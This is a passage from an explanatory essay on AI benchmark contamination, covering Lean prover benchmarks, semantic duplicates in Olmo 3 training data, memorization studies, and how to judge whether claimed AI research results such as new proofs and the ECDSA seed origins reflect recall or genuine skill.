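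Tactic skeletons have a similar weakness, since all proofs that consist only of `omega` share the same skeleton. The filter also covers only the training that Leang and colleagues did themselves. Their provers are based on Qwen3, a family of general-purpose models that may already have been trained on miniF2F.

Another approach is to divide a library of theorems carefully between training and testing. A random division often puts closely related theorems on both sides, such as one about adding a number on the left of an inequality and one about adding it on the right. A prover could then solve the test theorem by slightly editing the proof of the related training theorem. LeanDojo, a toolkit that Yang and colleagues released in 2023, offers a stricter division based on premises, the earlier theorems that a proof uses. Each test theorem's original proof must use at least one premise that no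 training proof used. A prover cannot have learned to use that premise from the training proofs, although it might find another proof that avoids it.

A lower score on this kind of test has more than one possible cause. Theorems with rarely used premises may be harder, or the prover may be unable to find the right premise in a large library. Splitting the theorems this way also doesn't prevent recall if the model has already trained on all of Mathlib, which is probably true of any model trained on public code.

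### Mistakes in the formal statements

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, which may differ from the problem its author intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the computer could certify a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. These counts are not error rates, because the versions overlap and half of the certified faults were of one type in one benchmark.

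Some faults come from Lean's conventions. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it replaces negative results with zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and it defines division by zero as zero. Other faults come from careless translation. One competition problem concerned an infinite word that repeats with a smallest period N. An earlier Lean translation required that no number below N be a period, but did not exclude zero. Every word repeats after zero steps, so the hypotheses contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them. A correct proof of that statement is no evidence of recall or of competence at the intended problem.

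Such faults can lower or raise a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then proved 3 of them and Kimina-Prover-8B proved 2. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, many faulty statements were weaker than the original problems and therefore easier to prove. Scores fell after these statements were repaired.

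As with altered mathematics problems, mistakes in new variants can lower a prover's score even if it wasn't relying on recall. The risk is greater for variants of miniF2F than for the original, which people have used and corrected for years.

### Near-perfect scores and research-level theorems

The best provers now solve nearly all of the older benchmarks. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) cite a reported score of 100% on miniF2F. Their own system, EasyProver, uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. It proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a Lean version of Putnam Competition problems from 1962 to 2023.

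Solutions to these problems have long been public in ordinary mathematical prose. A model could remember such a solution, but turning it into Lean would still take skill. *RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) provides some evidence of how much a known solution helps. It tested five provers on 613 theorems from six research projects in which mathematicians were writing recent or advanced results in Lean. The best prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved 8.8% of the theorems in 128 attempts when given only the formal statement, and 10.3% when also given a proof in ordinary prose. The gain was only 1.5 points for this small prover, but it might be much larger for a model that is better at writing Lean. Some of the prose proofs were also too brief to follow without knowing the project.

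The same prover had solved over 75% of the miniF2F test problems with only 32 attempts. Research theorems are harder. Their original proofs average 16.6 lines, and the theorems depend on definitions and lemmas specific to each project. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did best on a project about one case of Fermat's Last Theorem, where it proved up to 32.1% of the theorems. On a project in advanced analysis, no prover proved more than 2.7%. These results are for small provers from 2025 and don't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do.

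The projects were public before most of the provers came out, so the provers may have trained on them. Poiroux and colleagues argue that contamination would only raise the scores, which were low anyway. That is true of the scores above, but in those tests the researchers had also hidden each project's minor lemmas, so a prover that had memorized a proof using one of them could not have reused it unchanged. When the lemmas were available, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score without a prose proof rose from 8.8% to 14.7%. The lemmas may have left the prover less to prove, or they may have let it reuse memorized proofs. Repeating the comparison on a project that began after the prover's training cutoff would help separate these explanations.

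The length of the proofs is evidence against word-for-word copying. Poiroux and colleagues found that nearly all the successful proofs were longer than the human proofs of the same theorems. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's successful proofs were typically about 8 times as long as the originals, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's about 16 times. A prover reproducing the published proofs would not add so many steps, though it could still have memorized the main idea and filled in the details by trial and error.

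## If a model has not memorized the test, how far does its skill extend?

A prover that remembers the main idea of a proof but works out the details is somewhere between recall and competence. An exercise from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, shows how wide that range is. The task is to find the largest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any unbroken stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. For 110010, the answer is 2, from the stretch 00.

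| What the model trained on | What it has to do in the test |
|---|---|
| The same exercise with its solution | Repeat the solution |
| The exercise in other words, or solved in Java | Recognize the task and translate the solution |
| An exercise about the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of numbers | Notice that counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 makes the problems the same |
| Other kinds of programming | Find a method |

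Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied the middle of this range in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if it poses the same task in different words or supplies the key idea. One such duplicate is the exercise about the largest sum, which they found in the training data of the open model Olmo 3.

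### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's general training data and all the material its developers used to tune it afterwards, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They searched by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model judged whether the closest matches to each test item were duplicates, and a stronger model rechecked the matches that the first one flagged.

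They found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the 468 problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, and for every MBPP exercise. They consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only a sample and the judge missed some real duplicates. But false alarms could inflate the figures, since one is enough to make an item count as duplicated. When checked on 20 unrelated MBPP pairs, the first judge labeled them duplicates 4.5% of the time. At that rate, 100 unrelated pairs would produce at least one false duplicate 99% of the time. The recheck should have removed many of these, and for about 90% of the exercises the closest match was already a duplicate. The MBPP figure may therefore be too high, but probably not by much.

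The definition of a duplicate matters more than these errors. About 63% of the CodeForces duplicates were different problems that can be solved with the same algorithm. Only 27% restated the test problem, whether nearly word for word, paraphrased, or translated into another human or programming language. Much of the 75.9% therefore reflects exercises similar to the test problems.

A duplicate can also contain a bad solution. One CodeForces problem, about two players who take turns eating cakes, appears almost unchanged in the training data. The answer given there is to store a result for every possible set of remaining cakes, which is infeasible with up to 5,000 cakes. A duplicate of an MBPP exercise calculates the volume of a sphere in C, which rounds `4/3` down to 1, so the result is wrong.

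Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for shared runs of words or characters. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published methods on the duplicates they had found. The best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all of them together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all of them together removed 0.6%. This test is slightly unfair to the methods because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, so the remaining duplicates were partly the ones such filters miss. But a search for shared words is unlikely to find a problem that shares only an algorithm. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that also accepts similar words. This search flagged 36 cases of possible contamination that exact matching had missed, and manual checks confirmed semantic contamination in several of them.

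The search also found ordinary contamination. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training. The model's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

### Training on half of a benchmark

The researchers split each of three benchmarks in half to measure how far the benefit of duplicates extends. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark that served as a control. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalization.

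One of the benchmarks was MuSR, whose murder mysteries each have two suspects and follow a logical outline. A language model wrote the duplicates as new stories, using the same outlines or slightly altered ones. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions for training.

| Benchmark | Extra training | Trained half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
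| MuSR | new stories, same outlines | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | alternative solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training raised scores by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, so Olmo did not improve by remembering the answers to particular mysteries. It seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery from the solutions of Claude, which solves 91.6% of them. When the researchers instead used solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84%, Olmo reached only about 82%. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates made little difference.

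The new skill may be narrow. The outlines cover each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, so a model that learned to check these would do better on every MuSR mystery but not necessarily on other detective stories. Scores stayed flat on the control, a set of harder mysteries called True Detective. However, Olmo started at 28% on True Detective, where random guessing gives 24%. If it could barely follow the stories, it could have got better at weighing evidence without scoring higher. MuSR also includes puzzles about assigning three people to two jobs, which might have made a better control.

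The ZebraLogic results provide little evidence about transfer. Semantic duplicates didn't help, many of the "unseen" puzzles had been in Olmo's earlier training data, and the control was a set of science questions.

The MBPP results do not fit the shallow pattern. Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on the control, another set of short Python tasks called HumanEval, by 11.7 points. The gain on MBPP's own unseen half was smaller, at 7.2 points, and could be chance. The training solutions had an explanatory comment above each line of code, so the model may have learned to plan its code in comments, which would help on other coding tasks too.

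Training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised the score by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 on the other, which looks like memorization. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that small models whose training data included copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, also improved through "superficial memorization, not generalization". Duplicates with varied wording may encourage a model to learn the method, though on MuSR exact copies worked just as well.

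### Duplicates at a natural rate

Duplicates are a small part of a very large training set. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the 0.1% of training texts closest to each MBPP exercise and found that about 40% of them were duplicates. By that estimate, duplicates make up about 4 in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001).

They then tested this rate on MuSR. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each. These are the scores on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data:

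| Model | Without duplicates | With duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

The Qwen results are more convincing than the Olmo results. Olmo had not benefited after five passes, and about half of the later difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

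The rate is natural for a single item but not for the whole benchmark. Four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries made one training example in 20 a MuSR-style murder mystery, whereas the researchers had found none in Olmo's data. MBPP's rate is high because its exercises are things programmers write all the time. The gain of 10 to 11 points is therefore a fair estimate for a benchmark whose tasks are as common in training data as MBPP's, and probably too high for most others.

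### Removing the weights used for recitation

Researchers can also damage a model's ability to recite and see which other skills suffer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's loss, or prediction error, rises when its weights (the numbers set by training) move in a particular direction.

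Suppose one direction stores a single passage, with a curvature of 50 for that passage and zero for 999 other texts, so its average curvature is 0.05. Another direction, which the model uses for all 1,000 texts, has a curvature of only 1 for each, so its average is 1. Low average curvature therefore marks directions that the model uses for few texts.

The researchers estimated this average from about 20 million tokens of text. They split each weight matrix W into components:

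W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where component (i, j) has curvature of about λᵢμⱼ

Here vⱼ is a pattern in the signals entering the matrix and μⱼ is its average strength. Similarly, uᵢ is a pattern in how the loss responds to the signals leaving the matrix, and λᵢ is the strength of that response. C says how much of each component the matrix contains. In three late layers, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until they had 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The share of memorized passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities suffered less:

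| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, correctly reaching 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It could still set up the problem but could no longer do the sum.

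This doesn't prove that the original model had memorized the sum. Merullo and colleagues point out that precise calculation may need directions the model uses for little else. Ordinary text contains little arithmetic, so even a general procedure for addition could have a low average curvature, and the edit could remove it.

The choice of data used to calculate curvature matters. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) forced image classifiers to memorize wrong labels. In some layers, curvature separated memorized from general knowledge much better when they calculated it from correctly labelled images alone. To help settle the question about arithmetic, researchers could recalculate the curvature from text full of varied sums and repeat the edit. If the model could still do arithmetic, the sums would probably share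 a mechanism. If its arithmetic still got worse, separate memories would be more likely.

A model may also add by combining many partial rules that together usually give the right answer, rather than by using stored sums or a general procedure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic this way, with a "bag of heuristics". It also describes a small Llama model trained on arithmetic, whose accuracy collapsed when the numbers had more digits. Such a model can add numbers it has never seen together, so it isn't just recalling answers, but its skill doesn't extend far.

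The logical reasoning result also needs care, because many logic questions have only two possible answers. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edit seems to improve the model's reasoning about "False or not (True) and False". Both versions wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The original then combines this with "False" using "or" and gets the wrong answer. The edited model uses "and", which gives false whatever the first part is, so it gets the right answer despite its mistake. Open-book questions are better evidence that some skills survive the edit, since the model has to find the answer in a text.

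Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons associated with memorization or generalization. They trained models to add four numbers but to output a meaningless code whenever the last two were a particular pair. By adjusting selected neurons, they made a Llama model switch from the memorized code to the correct sum in 92.3% of cases. The switch was easy to check because memory and calculation gave different outputs, whereas on a benchmark they usually give the same one.

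### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to estimate which training documents made a particular answer more likely. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with influence functions, which approximate the effect of leaving a document out without retraining the model:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

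Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's loss on document x. The gradients ∇f and ∇L measure how f and L change with small changes in the weights, and H is the curvature of the total training loss. A document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

The researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two Cohere models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step sums, the slope of a line or simple equations. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the reasoning questions, they contained the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Yet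 for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, other documents in the collection contained the result of at least one step.

The documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to the others too, even though the numbers were different. Many of them, such as a piece of JavaScript that divides `y2 - y1` by `x2 - x1`, showed the method. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for every slope question included at least one that explained the calculation in code or mathematics.

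Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures rather than retrieving answers. The main alternative explanation is that the models relied on documents containing the answers, but these were too rare to appear in the sample, a small part of the training data. The researchers think this is unlikely for such simple sums, and the influence of documents that teach the right method supports their view. They also acknowledge that similar formatting explains some of the overlap between questions.

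This seems to conflict with the finding that arithmetic suffers when researchers remove the weights used for recitation. But Ruis and colleagues measured influence on the whole worked answer, which is mostly explanation. Only a few of its digits depend on calculation. A model could learn the explanation from many documents and still rely on narrow mechanisms for those digits. The edited model that reasoned correctly but then wrote 220 fits this account.

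*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) checked such estimates by retraining models. The study trained small models on web text and four kinds of arithmetic material, including problems that multiply and then add, and tested them on 200 problems that add and then multiply. Its tracing method, which follows the training process step by step, was good at predicting the effect of removing data over 100 steps, but could hardly predict it over a full run. The method's rankings of individual pieces of text didn't carry over to a second run with a different random starting point, but its results on which kinds of material mattered did. That is some reassurance about the earlier study, whose main conclusion is also about kinds of documents, though it used a different method.

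The researchers then removed one kind of material at a time from a model that was just beginning to learn the skill:

| Material removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 148 |
| Step-by-step explanations in words | 144 |
| The calculations as computer code | 139 |
| Single sums, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Worked examples in the format of the test | 0 |

Removing the single sums from the training data hurt performance somewhat, but without the worked examples the model learned nothing useful for the test, even though the remaining explanations and code showed the same kinds of calculation. The model could apply its skill to a new order of operations but apparently could not transfer it from one format to another. The model has only 152 million parameters, and larger ones may transfer skills more easily.

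Some evidence suggests that skill transfers between fields. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which training on code improved reasoning on tasks unrelated to programming. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) uses influence functions and finds that difficult programming problems help with mathematics, while easy ones help most with programming. But the benefits can be selective. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of data generated by simple algorithms improve particular reasoning skills.

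### Practice and competence

People also become competent by practising on many similar problems, and a student who works through hundreds of exercises before passing an exam with new ones hasn't cheated. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may aim to include every common task in the training data, and that models may be useful even if they generalize only shallowly. But they argue that developers should say so openly, and that handling cases that fall between familiar ones may not be the same as handling unfamiliar ones.

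The objection is right about the unseen mysteries. Qwen3 solved 69% of them after training on duplicates and 59% without that training, so its ability to solve MuSR mysteries had improved. Whether the training makes the score misleading depends on what people use the score for. MBPP includes tasks like picking the even numbers out of a list. A programmer who wants help with such tasks has no reason to discount a model's score because the model has practised them.

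MuSR is different because few people need a model that solves fictional murder mysteries. People care about the score as a sign that a model can reason about evidence in general, but practice on similar mysteries can raise the score without improving that ability. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compares the problem to schooling that prepares pupils for tests.

Duplicates also distort comparisons between models. If one developer's training data contains many MuSR-style mysteries and another's doesn't, a 10-point difference between their models' scores may not show which model would be better at investigating an insurance claim. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend publishing each result alongside the score on a related benchmark where the model already does much better than chance.

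## Which AI achievements could not have been recalled?

Comparing a benchmark with a related one can expose narrow practice, but the evaluator still has to guess what was in the training data. The evaluator has much less to guess when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved by the time its training ended, because the full answer could not have been in the training data.

Even when an answer is new, its ingredients can be in the training data. A new proof uses old definitions, theorems and techniques. An existing paper may even contain its key idea, which would make that paper a semantic duplicate in Spiesberger and colleagues' sense. A short answer is also poor evidence, because a model can guess it. For example, declaring a famous conjecture true takes no mathematical skill and may well be right. A proof is better evidence because it is too long to guess, and experts or a computer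 can check it.

### New proofs

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems with many constraints, each linking two unknown numbers. A constraint might require that x − y leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so that once someone chooses x, only one remainder will do for y. It is easy to find out whether all the constraints can hold at once. Subhash Khot conjectured that, with a large enough number in place of 7, it is NP-hard to tell cases where almost all of them can hold from cases where almost none can. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.)

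OpenAI published a proof by one of its models on October 6, 2026, with a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Such proofs typically rely on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a checker can find errors by reading a few symbols. Moshkovitz knew the codes people had tried, and described the new one as "not the long code, not the short code – some alien craziness". She thought a proof using a more natural code might also exist.

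Her reaction is good evidence that the model did not copy the central construction, but she sent these text messages on the first evening, and a longer reading could reveal closer precedents. She also complained that the paper mentions a lot of previous work without explaining how the proof can use it despite known impossibility results. The model therefore drew on existing research, as any human author would.

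It is very unlikely that anyone had already proved the Unique Games Conjecture without publishing the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), rumours of OpenAI's proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, on September 11. Three computer scientists then rushed to publish their own milestone result. Researchers in this field clearly hold some unpublished work, but anyone with a full proof would have had a strong reason to publish it then.

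The Unique Games proof was one of 372 sets of results that OpenAI released that day, and some of the others owe more to known methods. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page proof about the zeta function, which governs how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The proof shows that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, where nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. The model could have learned both methods in training, but not how to combine them.

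In another case, repeating expert opinion would have given the wrong answer. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation with access to a suitable classical lookup table. The model proved that it can, which Aaronson says is the opposite of what most researchers expected.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof by one of their models of the same new theorem, VP ≠ VNP. The theorem says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n table of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of n. The permanent is calculated like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations grows at least roughly as fast as exp((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's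 gives the weaker bound exp((log n)^(5/4)). If both models had reproduced one forgotten proof, the bounds would probably have matched.

### The origin of the curve seeds

The next example concerns the history of ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures. It relies on curves that the US National Security Agency supplied in the 1990s, each determined in part by a published number called a seed. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the agency never explained where the seeds came from. The best available explanation was that an employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by scrambling a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

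The seeds and this story had been online for years, so Claude may have trained on both. But the story was wrong, and a model that recalled it would have searched for a sentence. Claude instead found that the seeds came from `drand48`, an ordinary random number generator that had been initialized from the computer's clock.

Valsorda (2026) confirms this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing a separate program that follows the same recipe. If the generator starts from 01:52:34 Universal Time on August 16, 1997, its 1,842nd candidate is the seed of the curve P-256.

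The match could not plausibly be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and every published seed that Valsorda lists was among the first 7,026 candidates for its starting time. That makes about 4 × 10¹¹ combinations of time and position. A seed has 160 bits, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance that an unrelated seed would match one of the combinations is therefore about 1 in 3 × 10³⁶.

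It is harder to rule out that someone had described the recipe in an obscure document that Claude trained on. But Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, and nobody had claimed it. The recipe also produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the agency published, and nobody has explained why the agency skipped the rest. A model trained on the original program would probably have reproduced the rule for skipping them.

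People may have contributed to this result. Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic, including Steve Weis, who had written a history of the mystery. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee who gave Claude the problem did not mention the joke sentence. This avoided steering Claude towards a false lead, though Claude could have known the story anyway.

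### New records from an old technique

The curve records are new results from a method already in the literature. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions (apart from a finite number). Most curves have rank 0 or 1. The record was a curve of rank at least 28, found in 2006, until one of rank at least 29 was found in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31.

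Claude cannot have recalled these curves, and anyone can check the records by confirming that the points lie on the curve and are independent. But Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reports that all the new record curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. Elkies had found a surface that yields high-rank curves when sliced in the right way. The mathematician Andrej Dujella calls AI "a real participant in the search" but points out that a human built the surface.

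This resembles the cycling problem with new speeds, where the remembered answer is wrong but the remembered method still works. Using the method at this level takes far more skill than multiplying by a new speed, and it requires an enormous search. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part, estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves. They and another team have found three with rank at least 32. Since August, Li has found several surfaces that work about as well as the one Elkies found.

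The records are therefore good evidence that AI can help apply a known technique to new cases, but weak evidence that it can invent one. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. The researchers who found one of the rank-32 curves told Quanta Magazine that settling this seems to need a new idea, which neither a person nor a computer appears to have.

Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used a relatively simple prompt but know this field very well. Experts can help a model without telling it how to solve a problem, for example by choosing a problem that suits it or noticing when it has gone wrong.

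### Solutions that already existed

A problem listed as unsolved may already have a published solution. A website tracks many of the thousands of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that the site listed as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems.

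The literature search was useful, since it found papers that even a specialist had missed. But people who read that the problems had been "solved" took the result as evidence of mathematical reasoning.

The same mistake is less likely with the Unique Games Conjecture, because so many researchers were working on it that they would have noticed a published proof. It is more likely with obscure problems. Lean can't detect an earlier publication, since it only checks whether a proof is valid. An evaluator who wants to count a little-known problem as new therefore needs specialists to search for earlier solutions, including ones in other languages or with different terminology.

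Seven months later, an OpenAI model did produce a new answer to an Erdős problem. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gowers calls the model's result a milestone. The ideas were already in the literature, but nobody had used them to answer this question.

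### The disputed enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system whose function was unknown. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for overlooked systems like CRISPR, which scientists first noticed as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA and which is now the basis of a method for editing genes. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent noticed the DNA repeats just by looking at the sequence. The repeats led to the enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

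Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed. According to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), he considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude while using it as an assistant. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

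Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to a New York Times article that the Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If this is accurate, neither Claude nor the biologists could have got the finding from the Copenhagen team's chats. Independent discovery is quite plausible, since two groups that search similar DNA databases for similar patterns may well find the same one. But the reply doesn't address Mestre's suspicion about human guidance. To settle that, outsiders would need to see the agents' instructions and records of what the scientists told the agents during the search.

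The dispute mixes up scientific credit and competence. Whether the Copenhagen team found the system first matters for credit, but judging Claude's competence only depends on whether Claude or the people guiding it had access to that work. If neither did, an earlier discovery doesn't make Claude's search any less impressive. Evaluators look for results that are new to the world because those are the easiest to recognize as new to the model.

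### Recall, web search and human guidance

If a model did not work out an answer itself, it may have got the answer from its training data, a web search during the task, or people. Each source requires a different check. A model cannot recall the solution to a problem newer than its training cutoff, but with internet access it could still look up a recently published solution. Evaluators can prevent this by blocking internet access, or detect it by logging every page the model opens.

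A model can still recall answers without the internet, which may explain some of the tasks that a coding model passed after Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub. A test of the whole system should still allow searching, because a mathematician who uses a model with web access benefits from the papers it finds. The evaluator should then say that the result shows what the model can do with the internet, and report how often the model found a finished answer.

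Human guidance is harder to measure because it takes many forms. People may choose the problem, suggest a method, tell the model an attempt failed, or pick the best of a hundred answers. First Proof, in which mathematicians test AI on unpublished problems, requires all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. In its first round, in early 2026, OpenAI's models worked alongside human specialists for a week. The Sociable reports that this collaboration drew scrutiny.

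OpenAI said that most of the results in its October release came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). A single prompt leaves little room for guidance during the work, but it can still contain a valuable hint. OpenAI published the prompts for ten of the proofs, which Leech and colleagues criticize as too few. An evaluator can test how much a hint mattered by rerunning the same model without it.

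### How many attempts failed?

Even if a model reached a result without any of this help, one success doesn't show how often it succeeds. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 (9.3%). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372, about 234 problems, as fully solved. By that count, the model fully solved 5.9% of the problems it attempted. It proved special cases of another 27% of the 372.

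A success rate of 6% to 9% on open research problems is remarkable, and the failures are weak evidence against the model, since some of the problems may be too hard for anyone to solve. But the rate predicts performance only on similar problems. A list with more easy questions would have produced a higher rate, and Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%.

Readers can easily overestimate a model's reliability if they don't know how many problems it tried. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten earlier solutions, a success rate of about 2%. If the rumour is true, the ten solutions are no less valid, and luck alone could hardly have produced them. But someone who saw only the ten might expect the model to solve the next problem too, when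 it would probably fail.

Failures do little harm when Lean can detect them. Of the 372 sets of results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

Most work has no such automatic check. The Sociable reports that in the first round of First Proof, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but people who can't tell a good business plan or diagnosis from a bad one still face this problem when they ask a model for one.

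Success on very hard problems also doesn't guarantee reliability on ordinary ones. Even the strongest models were somewhat inconsistent on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam. Someone who wants a model to process invoices learns more from its error rate on 1,000 invoices than from its proof of a famous conjecture.

### What a capability claim should report

A claim that a model has a certain skill should include enough detail for readers to judge whether recall, outside help or selection could explain the results. The example in this table is invented:

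| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the model could have seen the items | Mathematicians posed 100 conjectures after the training cutoff, and specialists found no existing solutions |
| Tools, search and human help | Lean and Python, no internet, one fixed prompt and three attempts per problem |
| A comparison that shows the effect of exposure | The model proved 30 of the new conjectures, and 42 of 100 similar problems with published proofs |
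| The range of tasks and all failures | Combinatorics and number theory only, with every problem counted |

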